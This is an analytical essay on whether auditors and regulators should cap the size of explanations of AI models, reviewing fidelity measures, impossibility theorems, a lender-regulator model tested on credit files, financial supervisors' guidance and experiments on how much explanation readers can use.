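# Complexity budgets for model explanations: should auditors and regulators set them?

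## What a complexity budget on an explanation is

A complexity budget is a limit that an overseer sets on the size of a developer's explanation of an AI model. An overseer is an auditor, regulator or other outsider who has to judge a model without having built it. The limit is stated in units that people can count. A bank might have to summarise its loan model in at most ten if-then rules. An employer might have to explain in at most two pages of plain text how its software ranks job applicants. An AI laboratory might have to present a circuit of at most fifty edges to show how a neural network does some task. A circuit is the part of a network that is enough to carry out one task, described as nodes joined by edges.

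An explanation, in this setting, is any description of how a model behaves, or of why it gave a particular output, that is smaller than the model itself. A developer could give an overseer all the billions of numbers that make up a large language model, but nobody could read that complete account. Any explanation that people can read leaves something out. A complexity budget limits the size of an explanation but doesn't by itself determine what the explanation includes.

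Some explanation software already trades accuracy against brevity. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the complicated one near that case. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes LIME as choosing the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g mimics the complicated model f near the case, π defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complex g is. Ω acts as a penalty, so LIME adds another rule only if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the added complexity. Whoever runs the software decides how heavy the penalty is. A complexity budget replaces the penalty with a hard limit, set by somebody other than the developer.

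### Capping the model, capping the explanation

A limit of "at most ten rules" can apply either to a model or to its explanation. Under a model cap, the bank may lend only by a model of at most ten rules. The overseer can then read the exact rules used to make decisions, but the limit may make those decisions worse. Under an explanation cap, the bank may use a neural network of any complexity, as long as it describes the network in at most ten rules. This limit doesn't change the lending decisions, but the rules the overseer reads may not match what the network does.

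Whether the explanation covers one decision or the whole model also makes a large difference. Ten rules can explain why a bank refused one applicant much more fully than they can explain whom it refuses in general. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, a mathematical treatment of how well short descriptions can match complex models, proves that the best explanation of a neighbourhood is never worse, at a given size, than the best explanation of the whole model, because the whole-model explanation can also be used for the neighbourhood.

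A local explanation can often be very short. Suppose a credit score cannot move by more than L points when an application changes by one unit. If one application scores 640, then the statement "the score is about 640" is correct to within δ points for every application within a distance of δ/L from it. That statement fits any budget but explains almost nothing.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) turns this worry into a conjecture that a model can have a useful explanation for each of its decisions only if the model is already simple. It measures usefulness by comparing all the models that would have given a decision with those that would also have produced the same explanation. It finds that two popular kinds of explanation, gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in each input) and counterfactuals (changed inputs that would have flipped the decision),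 are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Counterfactuals become informative once the reader may assume a limit like L on how fast the output changes. So a short explanation of one refusal may be perfectly accurate and still leave the reader unable to predict the decision on the next applicant.

The same problem occurs with credit data. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) treated explanations of individual positive decisions as rules and tested whether other people who fitted them also got positive decisions. With LIME's explanations, the false positive rate was 19.78% on data from the American credit-scoring company FICO, 15.71% on a German credit data set and 3.33% on a third set of loans. The other methods it compared had a rate of zero on all three, so explanations of single decisions need not fail in this way. An overseer still has to check,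 because a LIME explanation looks just as tidy when it fails.

### Fidelity, and the other seven applicants

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, usually measured as the share of cases where the two agree. The measure is old for this field. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists work from 1995 onwards that compares the outputs of a simple stand-in with those of the model it describes.

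Suppose a bank's loan model is a large neural network, and the bank submits a five-rule summary of it to an overseer. The overseer runs 100 past applications through both. The rules and the network agree on 93 of them, so the summary's fidelity is 93%. On the other seven, the rules give a different result from the network.

The seven disagreements could be borderline cases, scattered at random, which would be little cause for concern. But suppose that eight of the 100 applicants had recently moved to the country, and that the network refuses seven of them although the rules would approve them. The rules then match the network's decisions for all 92 other applicants but for only one of the eight newcomers, and total agreement is still 93 out of 100. The five rules accurately describe how the bank treats most people, but they omit its refusal of most newcomers, which is what a discrimination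 inquiry would be looking for.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes the overall error as an average of the errors in separate regions, weighted by each region's share of the test cases. A small region can therefore have a large error without raising the total much. Burger measured this effect on an artificial problem by training a small neural network to separate two classes of points and picking 50 points where the network was close to undecided. Burger then fitted a simple explanation around each point and tested it on fresh points nearby. The mean squared gap between the explanation's probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 in the zone closest to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points fell in that zone, so the average mostly reflected the error elsewhere.

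A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If the network refuses only seven of the 100 applicants, a "summary" that has no rules and approves everybody also scores 93%. Burger's remedy is a skill score, which is one minus the explanation's disagreement with the model divided by the disagreement of a stated, simpler baseline. Measured against "approve everybody", the five rules score 1 − 7/7 = 0 if the network refuses seven people, and 1 − 7/35 = 0.8 if it refuses 35. For lopsided data, *Unifying VXAI* reports another fix, which is to compute fidelity separately for each class, here the refused and the approved. Both methods might still miss a problem with the newcomers, so the overseer has to think of testing them as a group.

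Fidelity measures how closely an explanation agrees with the model and doesn't directly measure whether the model is any good. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found simple stand-ins that closely tracked a neural network but, in several cases, predicted real outcomes worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. A faithful explanation of a bad loan model reproduces the model's mistakes, and an overseer should want it to.

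### The loss curve

How much fidelity does a given budget cost? Fix a model f and a unit of size, say rules. For each budget k, consider every possible explanation of size at most k and take the smallest error that any of them achieves. Call that number ε(k). Plotted against k, it is the loss curve. In Rao's notation,

ε(k) = inf { E(f, g) : size of g ≤ k },

where E(f, g) is the error of explanation g and "inf" means the smallest value, or the limit if explanations get ever closer to a value without reaching it. The error can be an average over the cases that the overseer expects, as with the seven in 100, or it can be the worst error on any input whatever. The average suits an overseer who wants the general picture. The worst case suits one who is worried about a single disaster, and it is never smaller than the average.

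The curve never rises as k grows. A developer with a budget of six rules can hand in the best five-rule list unchanged, so the best error at six is no higher than the best error at five. The same argument works for any unit, including edges or pages. But it applies only to the best explanation within each budget. A real developer with a bigger budget may well hand in a worse explanation, through carelessness or for some other reason.

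The guarantee that the curve never rises is weak. An overseer would also want to know the curve's shape, which theory does little to settle. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, studied the same kind of curve for strings of bits, where the "explanation" is a shorter description that reproduces the string with some bits wrong. They proved that the curves of individual strings can take roughly any shape. In one of their examples, the share of wrong bits drops from a third to a sixth almost all at once, when the description reaches about 8% of the string's length. An overseer who set the limit just below that point would double the error while barely shortening the description.

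*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi, Esposito and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any yes-or-no model and any set of simple questions, exactly one of three cases holds for decision trees (flowcharts) built from those questions. In the first, the trees cannot approximate the model to arbitrary accuracy, so some error remains however large the budget. In the second, they can, but no general formula bounds how deep the tree must be for a given accuracy. In the third, trees of one fixed depth are enough for every accuracy and every population of cases, so a budget set at that depth sacrifices essentially no accuracy.

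### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two recent papers show that short explanations of complex models must lose something. Both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Rao uses it to measure the size of models and their explanations. For a model f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input.

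Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, an explanation differs from the model f on at least one input if its complexity is below K(f) by more than a fixed constant. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. The proof starts from the 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of at most k bits, which compute at most that many functions. If K(f) is greater than k, the model is not one of those functions, because no program that short computes it. Two functions that agree on every input are the same function, so each of those functions disagrees with the model on at least one input.

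The list is also very short compared with the range of possible models. Ten yes-or-no questions on a loan form distinguish 1,024 kinds of applicant, and a model may approve or refuse each kind, which gives 2^1024 possible models. Descriptions of up to 100 bits cover fewer than 2^101 of them. (Real loan models are far more regular than a random pick from that range, and this is why summaries work at all.)

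Rao derives a trilemma for regulators from the theorem. They cannot simultaneously have models as capable as developers can make them, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Rao sees three ways out. A regulator can restrict the models, which amounts to a model cap. It can tolerate some error and set standards for how much, which is an explanation cap that openly acknowledges the error. Or it can give up on explanations that humans can follow. Rao advises regulators to state a maximum size and a maximum error together, which pairs the budget with a fidelity floor, the minimum fidelity an explanation must reach. The pair has to lie on or above the loss curve. If the best possible five-rule summary of the bank's network reaches 93% fidelity, the bank cannot meet a requirement of five rules and 95% with that network. A single standard for a whole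 industry has to be feasible for the model that is hardest to explain.

But the trilemma is stronger than what the theorem proves. Rao gets from "some error" to "non-negligible error" by using a lower bound equal to the smallest possible change in a single output. For a yes-or-no loan model, that is one wrong answer about one kind of applicant. The bound is the same whether the model exceeds the budget by a hundred bits or a hundred billion. The one wrong answer might also be about an applicant aged 300, in which case the average error over real applicants is zero.

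Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, published a four-way version in May 2026. Their four conditions are a complex environment, good performance by the model, an explanation short enough for people to interpret, and complete faithfulness, meaning that the explanation alone suffices to recover the model's output probabilities to any precision. No model and explanation can meet all four. Leaving out a small logarithmic term and a constant, their inequality reads

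average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answers.

"Surprise" is −log Q, where Q is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so a good model has low surprise. The length of the explanation is the length of its text in bits. Kolmogorov complexity appears only on the right-hand side, as the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the input.

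The proof treats the explanation as part of a compression scheme. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities, and a standard code can then specify the right answer in about −log Q more bits, where Q is the probability the model gives that answer. The explanation and code together describe the right answer, so their combined length is at least that of its shortest description. If the model is good, the code is short, so complex answers require a long explanation. The inequality already applies to explanations of single inputs, so explaining one decision instead of the whole model does not avoid it if the explanation must be completely faithful.

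The obvious step is to drop the demand for complete faithfulness, and Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete. But their theorem covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't establish how long an explanation must be to be 99% faithful, or 93%. One of their side results is hopeful, because it shows that giving up a little performance can sometimes make a full explanation much shorter. They construct cases in which a model comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance while its full explanation is shorter, by any chosen margin, than a full description of the process it imitates.

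The theorems establish that some loss is certain, but not whether it is large. They also cannot supply the number for a budget, because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Vereshchagin and Vitányi note that one can approximate it from above but not from below. For example, a program that compresses a model to ten gigabytes shows that ten gigabytes are enough, but does not rule out that one page would be enough. An overseer therefore has to use units like rules, edges and pages, and find out by experiment how much is lost under a limit in each.

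One reason to set a budget anyway is that the reader's time is limited. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night at 238 words a minute gets through about 4 billion bits a year, while a model with one billion parameters, small for 2026, holds 16 billion. Even in a far shorter explanation, a developer could bury something on page 900 that they don't want the overseer to notice, and a limit would prevent this. But the developer may then cut what the overseer most needs. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that readable substitutes for a model inevitably drop its higher-order interactions, where two harmless facts together produce a refusal, and that explanations written after the fact for compliance leave room to conceal bias. Details like the seven newcomers are the first to be lost in a summary of average behaviour. Under a tight budget, the bank could leave them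 out and truthfully say there was no room.

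## Whether to limit the model, limit its explanation, or set no limit

An overseer who worries that a bank will leave the newcomers out of its summary could instead limit the complexity of the model itself. The bank then couldn't hide a policy on newcomers, but its lending decisions might get worse. So an overseer has to decide whether to limit the model, the explanation, or neither before choosing a unit or a number.

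Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat this choice as a game between a lender and a regulator and test their solution on American credit files. They conclude that limiting the model's complexity is usually a mistake, and that the regulator does better by constraining a short explanation, provided the explanation is about the right thing.

### A lender, a regulator and k variables

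The lender can build a scoring function of any complexity to predict from an applicant's credit file whether they will repay. The regulator's goals differ slightly from the lender's, such as wanting smaller gaps between racial groups or more caution about recessions. The regulator cannot read the whole scoring function and sees only an explanation of it, which is a linear regression of the lender's scores on k variables from the credit file, where k is the explanation's budget. The regression consists of k weights and a constant that reproduce the scores as well as any weighted sum of those variables can.

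The regulator moves first and has two options. Under a model cap, the lender must score applicants using only a weighted sum of k variables. In the theory, the regulator sets the weights. Under an explanation constraint, the lender may use any function, as long as the regression of its scores has the weights the regulator demands. The lender then picks the most accurate such function.

This constraint is stronger than a cap on the explanation's length alone. Under a five-variable cap, the lender could submit five weights that the regulator finds unacceptable and still comply. Here the regulator also decides what the five weights must be, so the lender has to change its model until the description matches them.

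Write f_L for the score that the lender would choose if left alone, β_L for the weights in its regression, β_R for the weights that the regulator demands, and x_S for the k variables. The lender's best response is

f(x) = β_R·x_S + (f_L(x) − β_L·x_S).

The lender replaces its own weights with the regulator's and keeps the rest of its preferred model, so the regulator controls only what the explanation covers.

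The choice of variables therefore matters a great deal. One of the paper's examples is a home-equity credit line, which lets people borrow against their house. People who have one repay better than others in good times and worse in a downturn. The lender cares mostly about good times, and the regulator about downturns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is one variable and scores run from 0 to 100. Half of the applicants have defaulted before, half have a credit line, and the two facts are unrelated. Lender and regulator agree on the average score and that a past default should lower the score by 40 points, but the lender wants to add 10 points for a credit line and the regulator wants to subtract 10.

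Under a model cap, the regulator has the lender use past default as the one variable, because it matters most. The score then ignores credit lines, and every applicant's score is 5 points away from the one the regulator thinks right. Suppose instead that the lender may use both facts but must explain its scores in terms of past default. The explanation shows a 40-point deduction for a past default, exactly as the regulator wants, but the lender still adds 10 points for a credit line. Every applicant's score is now 10 points off, which is worse than under the cap. If the regulator asks about credit lines instead, it can insist that the lender deduct points for them, and the lender will deduct 40 points for a past default without being told to. Every applicant then gets the score the regulator wanted.

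### When a model cap is better

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this comparison. Write f_R for the regulator's ideal score. From the regulator's point of view, a complex model with a constrained explanation beats a capped model if and only if

min over β of E[(f_L(x) − f_R(x) − β·x_S)²] < min over β of E[(f_R(x) − β·x_T)²],

where E is the average over applicants, x_S are the variables in the explanation, and x_T are the variables in the capped model. The left side is whatever the explanation fails to capture of the disagreement between the two parties. The right side is whatever a simple model fails to capture of the regulator's ideal. So the regulator should allow complex models when the disagreement is easier to describe than the ideal model. In the credit-line example, the right side is 25 (5 points squared). The left side is 100 for an explanation about past defaults and 0 for one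 about credit lines.

The proof compares the regulator's best choice in each case. Under the constraint, the lender's final score is f_L plus a weighted sum, and the regulator chooses the sum that cancels as much of f_L − f_R as possible. Under the cap, the final score is itself a weighted sum, and the regulator chooses the one closest to f_R. Each side of the inequality is the squared error that remains in one of these cases.

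Blattner and colleagues take the theorem as a strong argument against model caps, since a cap is the better policy only if the disagreement is about as large and as complicated as the ideal model itself. That seems right for credit scoring with hundreds of useful variables. But the theorem also supports caps in some settings. If a weighted sum of five variables comes very close to the regulator's ideal, the right side is almost zero, and even a small disagreement that the explanation misses makes the cap better.

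In the theory, the best policy is to set no limit when two parties differ only in the mix of cases they face. Suppose that a vendor trains a medical screening tool on its own sample of patients, and a hospital with a different mix of patients wants to use it. Both agree on how likely a patient with a given record is to have the disease. A fully flexible model estimates the risk correctly for every kind of patient, so the difference in mix doesn't matter. A simple model can't do this, so the vendor has to favour some kinds of patients over others, and it favours those that are common in its own sample. A cap on complexity would therefore create a conflict between vendor and hospital that did not exist before. The result requires the vendor's sample to cover every kind of patient the hospital sees. It also ignores the problem of limited data, which usually makes a real tool worst on the patients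 its makers saw least often.

### General-purpose and targeted explanations

Within the same complexity budget, a general-purpose explanation covers the variables that best reproduce the lender's scores overall, while a targeted explanation covers whatever worries the overseer. Blattner and colleagues call the general-purpose kind "agnostic" and note that many explanation tools are designed to produce it.

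Theorem 2 says which k variables the targeted explanation should use: the set S that makes min over β of E[(f_L(x) − f_R(x) − β·x_S)²] as small as possible. This is the left side of Theorem 1, so the regulator should pick the variables that best predict the disagreement, even if they are poor at predicting the score. (The regulator chooses them before the lender has seen its data, so the full theorem averages over what the data might turn out to be.)

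For gaps between groups, the answer is simple. Suppose that the regulator subtracts a penalty of λ times the gap in average scores between the majority and the minority. Blattner and colleagues show that its ideal score is then

f_R(x) = f_L(x) − c·(g(x) − ḡ), with c = λ / (2ḡ(1 − ḡ)),

where g(x) is the probability that somebody with credit file x belongs to the majority and ḡ is the majority's share of all applicants. The regulator would like to lower each score in proportion to how much the file looks like a majority applicant's. The disagreement is therefore just a multiple of g(x), and the best variables for the explanation are those that best predict group membership.

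Such an explanation can score badly on fidelity as people usually measure it. The bank's five-rule summary had a fidelity of 93% and was a good general-purpose explanation, but it missed the newcomers. A targeted explanation might be one line about how the network treats newcomers, and it would be nearly useless for predicting what happens to everybody else.

### The test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012, each with 518 variables such as past defaults, balances and card limits. They used 80% of the files to build models and the rest to test them. The models predicted whether a borrower would avoid default on the new card for 24 months. The complex model used boosted trees, a sequence of many small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. No model used race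 directly, but the researchers inferred from names and addresses which borrowers belonged to a minority. These borrowers made up about 20% of the sample.

The budget was k = 5 variables. There are about 300 billion ways to choose five variables out of 518, so Blattner and colleagues used a standard shortcut. They ran a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and raised the penalty until five variables were left. They then trained the trees without constraint and swapped the weights as in the formula for the lender's best response. They counted an applicant as approved if the predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The gaps below are the majority's figure minus the minority's, in percentage points.

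| Policy | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Model cap, lender chooses the weights | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Model cap, regulator chooses the weights | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general-purpose explanation | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
| The regulator's ideal complex model | −2.33 | 0.92 | 0.1077 |

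The targeted explanation all but closed the approval gap, and did so with less error than either version of the model cap. It is easier to judge the errors against a crude baseline. Predicting the average for everyone would give a squared error of about 0.130. Measured from there, the unconstrained trees explain 28% of the variation in repayment, the constrained trees about 21%, and the lender's five-variable model 15%. (The paper's introduction has the simple model narrowing the approval gap by only 1.0 points. The results table has it falling from 4.55 to 1.79, and 1.00 is the gap that remains when the regulator chooses the weights.)

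The two explanations had two variables in common. The other variables in the general-purpose explanation were records of trouble, such as the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been overdue. Those in the targeted explanation were signs of access to credit, including the average card limit and whether the borrower pays the card off each month. In the lender's preferred model, a higher card limit lowered predicted default, with a weight of −0.040. The regulator's constraint moved that weight to +0.008, so a higher limit no longer lowered predicted default. A general-purpose explanation would not have shown the regulator that weight.

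In the second application, the regulator cares only about error in a downturn, while the lender gives downturns a weight of 20%. Blattner and colleagues took 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in a downturn. Error in a downturn was 0.1778 with no limit, 0.1959 under a five-variable model that the lender chose, 0.1564 with a general-purpose explanation and 0.1555 with a targeted one. The targeted explanation did little better than the general-purpose one because past trouble with debt predicts both ordinary defaults and defaults in a downturn, so the two explanations covered similar things.

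Blattner and colleagues conclude that both sides prefer the constrained complex models to any simple model, but the paper's own figures show the lender doing better with a simple model it chooses itself. When good times are weighted at 80% and bad times at 20%, the lender's error is 0.123 with a five-variable model of its choice and 0.130 or 0.131 under the two constraints. The lender prefers the constraints only if the alternative is a five-variable model whose weights the regulator picks, which raises the error to 0.142. The regulator still does much better with complex models. But lenders might lobby for a model cap that let them choose the weights, and the regulator would be wrong to take this as a sign that caps are strict.

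Blattner and colleagues also repeated both applications with ten and with twenty variables, and found the same pattern.

### What the result depends on

The regulator has to know where the disagreement lies. In the experiment it knew this exactly, because the researchers gave it a racial label for every borrower and a formula for its own preferences. A regulator that has never thought of newcomers as a group can't target an explanation at them, and an explanation with the wrong target can be worse than a model cap, as the credit-line example shows. To work out which weights to demand for the group case, the regulator also needs data on who repaid, who belongs to which group, and the values of the five variables. It doesn't need a complex model of its own, because regressing actual repayment on the five variables gives the same weights, apart from sampling error, as regressing a perfect predictor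 of repayment on them.

A regulator with all of that could often skip the explanation. If it has a racial label for every applicant, it can run the lender's model on past files, measure the approval gap, and forbid a gap above some number. Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator can act only through the explanation, and for group gaps this looks to me like the weakest part of their set-up. The assumption is more reasonable for a downturn that hasn't happened yet. They consider fining lenders for bad results after the fact, but argue that fines come late, punish bad luck along with bad choices, and make lenders too cautious. These are good objections for defaults, which take years to show up, but a regulator can see an approval gap on the first day.

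The gap is also near zero partly because of the cutoff. For any score between 0 and 1, the approval gap averaged over all cutoffs equals the gap in average scores. Under the targeted explanation, average scores still differed by about 4 points, so the approval gap must be larger at some other cutoffs than it is at 85%. A lender that used the score to set interest rates would still treat the two groups differently. Everyone in the sample already had a card, so the "approvals" leave out people whom lenders had turned away.

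The lender also has to obey the constraint. In the game, it wants accuracy and has no wish to discriminate, so it meets the constraint and changes nothing else. The researchers applied the constraint themselves, by arithmetic, and nobody tried to get round it. A lender that wanted fewer minority customers could accept the five weights and use the other 513 variables to lower their scores in ways that a regression on the five would not detect.

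Finally, the capped model in the experiment was a weak one, a plain linear regression. Researchers who build small models with more care often get much closer to complex ones. Results in the paper's appendix suggest, however, that the model's form was not the main problem. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, against 0.0934 for the trees. About 85% of the extra error under the lender's five-variable model therefore comes from dropping variables, and 15% from replacing the trees with a linear regression. A regression on a single number, a commercial credit score, had an error of 0.1031, the same as the trees under the targeted constraint. This comparison slightly favors the credit score, since it packs many facts about a borrower into one figure and nobody in the test tried to remove its racial gap. Still, "at most five variables" can be a harsh limit or a very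 loose one, depending on what counts as a variable.

### Requiring full explanations for customers

The explanations discussed so far go to a regulator. Consumer groups often ask for a rule that companies explain everything to customers, which is the opposite of a ceiling. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) argue in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* that such a rule can leave both companies and customers worse off.

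They imagine two companies that sell an AI-based product, such as a loan. Each chooses a quality q, which costs it βq², and a price p. The explanation level ξ runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). A lender that scores applicants on eight features might explain two of them at a low level and six at a high one. A customer's benefit from buying, apart from a constant, is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)·|x − e|,

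where θ is how much the customer cares about quality, |x − e| is how badly the company's way of explaining suits that customer, and t is how much a bad fit matters.

At full explanation, ξ = 1 and the last term disappears. Customers like full explanation, but the companies then differ in one fewer way, so they compete harder on price and their profits fall. In part of the model's range, both companies make losses and leave the market, so customers get nothing. If the two companies explain in the same way, the model has no stable outcome when the required level of explanation is above 4/(9βt). With βt = 0.8, for example, the best requirement is about 56% of a full explanation.

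The paper's results are more favorable to regulation than its title suggests. In the model, a requirement set at a well-chosen level generally leaves society at least as well off as a rule that lets companies opt out. Without regulation, companies may withhold part of the explanation even though providing it costs them nothing. The journal version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2025), compares policies by how much consumers gain and finds that flexible policies do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

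I would not put much weight on this when deciding on a complexity budget. The harm comes from price competition between two companies, and the model doesn't include an overseer who reads explanations to look for discrimination. Customers in the model enjoy having an explanation but never learn from it that a company has treated them badly. In one of the two cases, the "harm" is that the equations have no stable solution, which leaves a gap in the model's predictions but doesn't show that anyone loses. Mohammadi and colleagues also assume in the 2022 version that explaining more never reduces accuracy. They do give a reason to doubt that a regulator should always ask for more explanation, but choosing not to require full explanation is very different from limiting how much a company may explain.

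### What financial supervisors accept

Banks and insurers already use models that nobody can read in full, so financial supervisors have had to take a position, and they have mostly avoided hard caps. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, September 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that existing rules on model risk rarely mention explainability. (The views are the authors' own and don't bind the BIS.) But the rules require banks to document a model's logic, have independent staff validate it, and make sure the board understands it well enough to challenge it. A large neural network may fail all three requirements. The rules also require the most scrutiny for the riskiest models, and a model that people can't explain counts as riskier, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strongest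 demand for explanation.

Some of these rules, taken literally, come close to a model cap. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms that a model from an outside supplier is not fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. *Explainability of an AI system*, a commentary from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, says that a strict reading of current guidelines effectively bans the most advanced models.

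Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would prefer supervisors to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance. They suggest first asking developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on a simpler one across a variety of scenarios. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, the supervisor could allow it even though it falls short of the usual standard of explanation. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the bank would have to compensate with frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are stable, closer monitoring, human oversight, and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions. For important uses, the bank should also be ready to switch the model off quickly.

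This is a sensible trade-off, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't say how large an acceptable shortfall is or how to measure it, and CDBF makes the same criticism. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that the usual explanation tools can be inaccurate and unstable, and can produce plausible explanations that mislead. To address this, they propose requiring several methods side by side, which means more explanation. An overseer who took that advice and also wanted a budget would have to decide whether the limit applied to each explanation or to all of them together.

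They are stricter about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. A bank that underestimates its risks can hold less capital, so its interests differ from the regulator's. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or applying a tougher output floor. An output floor is a minimum capital requirement, based on a standard formula, that applies even if the bank's own model produces a lower figure. It works even if the supervisor understands nothing about the model, because it limits the result directly.

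Insurance supervisors are more open to simple models. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, published final guidance in July 2025 that permits a cap on model complexity but doesn't require one. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or they could let a traditional model make the decisions and use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune it. The second option is an attractive compromise, because the supervisor can read the model that makes the decisions and the insurer still learns where that model goes wrong. Supervisors could also allow a complex system on the condition that the insurer uses explanation tools such as LIME. Where the risks are high or the tools are too limited,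 the insurer could consider a simpler model. But IAIS also allows systems that nobody can explain to the desired level, as long as the insurer adds and documents measures like human oversight.

American bank regulators moved further from hard limits in 2026. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and that more complex models should be tested more rigorously, but it sets no maximum complexity. A bank may check whether a model is sound by examining its theory, but the guidance suggests that measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical for some models. A bank could therefore validate a model by benchmarking it, without writing an explanation.

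Regulators also will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew the model-risk booklet in the handbook for national bank examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had relied on that booklet for much of their account of what American regulators said about explainability, including the instruction to decide whether a model's level of explainability suited its use.

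The new guidance does reward one kind of simplicity. Its definition of a "model" excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that replaced its neural network with ten rules written by its loan officers might fall outside the guidance, even if the rules were bad.

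## How much explanation a reader can use

An overseer who decides to limit an explanation's complexity still has to choose where to set the limit. Fidelity alone can't settle this, because loss never rises as the budget grows, so a bigger budget always looks at least as good as a smaller one. The case for a limit has to rest on how much explanation a reader can use.

Suppose the bank's summary agrees with its network on 93% of applicants, and a supervisor applies the summary's rules correctly 90% of the time. The supervisor will then predict about 84% of the network's decisions, which is 0.93 × 0.90 plus a few cases where a slip cancels an error in the rules. A longer summary might agree with the network on 97% of applicants, but if the supervisor applies it correctly only 80% of the time, the success rate falls to about 78%. These figures are hypothetical and assume that slips happen at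 random, but they suggest that the ceiling belongs at the size beyond which readers predict less accurately, and finding that size takes experiments on readers.

### Two weights or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of features. Some people got a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others got a version with eight, which added features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, some people saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and on ordinary apartments the two versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in how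 people did on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that saw no model. People who saw two weights were clearly the best at predicting the model's price. People who saw all eight did worst, behind even those who saw the model without its weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned that last comparison, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower apartment prices. So eight numbers can be too many for a layperson working through a dozen apartments.

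But an overseer mostly wants to catch a model's mistakes, and here the results are much less encouraging. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. Their estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were also further from the actual sale price than those of people who couldn't see the weights. People with no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than people who had one.

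The later experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an odd layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights had overloaded people, who then failed to notice the extra bathrooms. The note helped even though it made the display longer, so a budget too tight to allow it would have left readers worse off.

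### What an extra line costs

The apartment experiments compared only two sizes. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested more sizes and separated length from other things that make rules hard to read. The researchers wrote rules by hand about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. The rule sets had two, five or ten lines. In separate experiments, the researchers changed how many new concepts the rules used and how often the same condition came up. A new concept is a combination of conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy", that recurs in the rules, whether or not it has a name.

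Participants answered three kinds of question. They predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or worked out whether a change to one fact would change the result. These are the estimated extra seconds per correct answer:

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
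| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| A "what if" question instead of a prediction (length experiment) | 13.7 | 21.0 |

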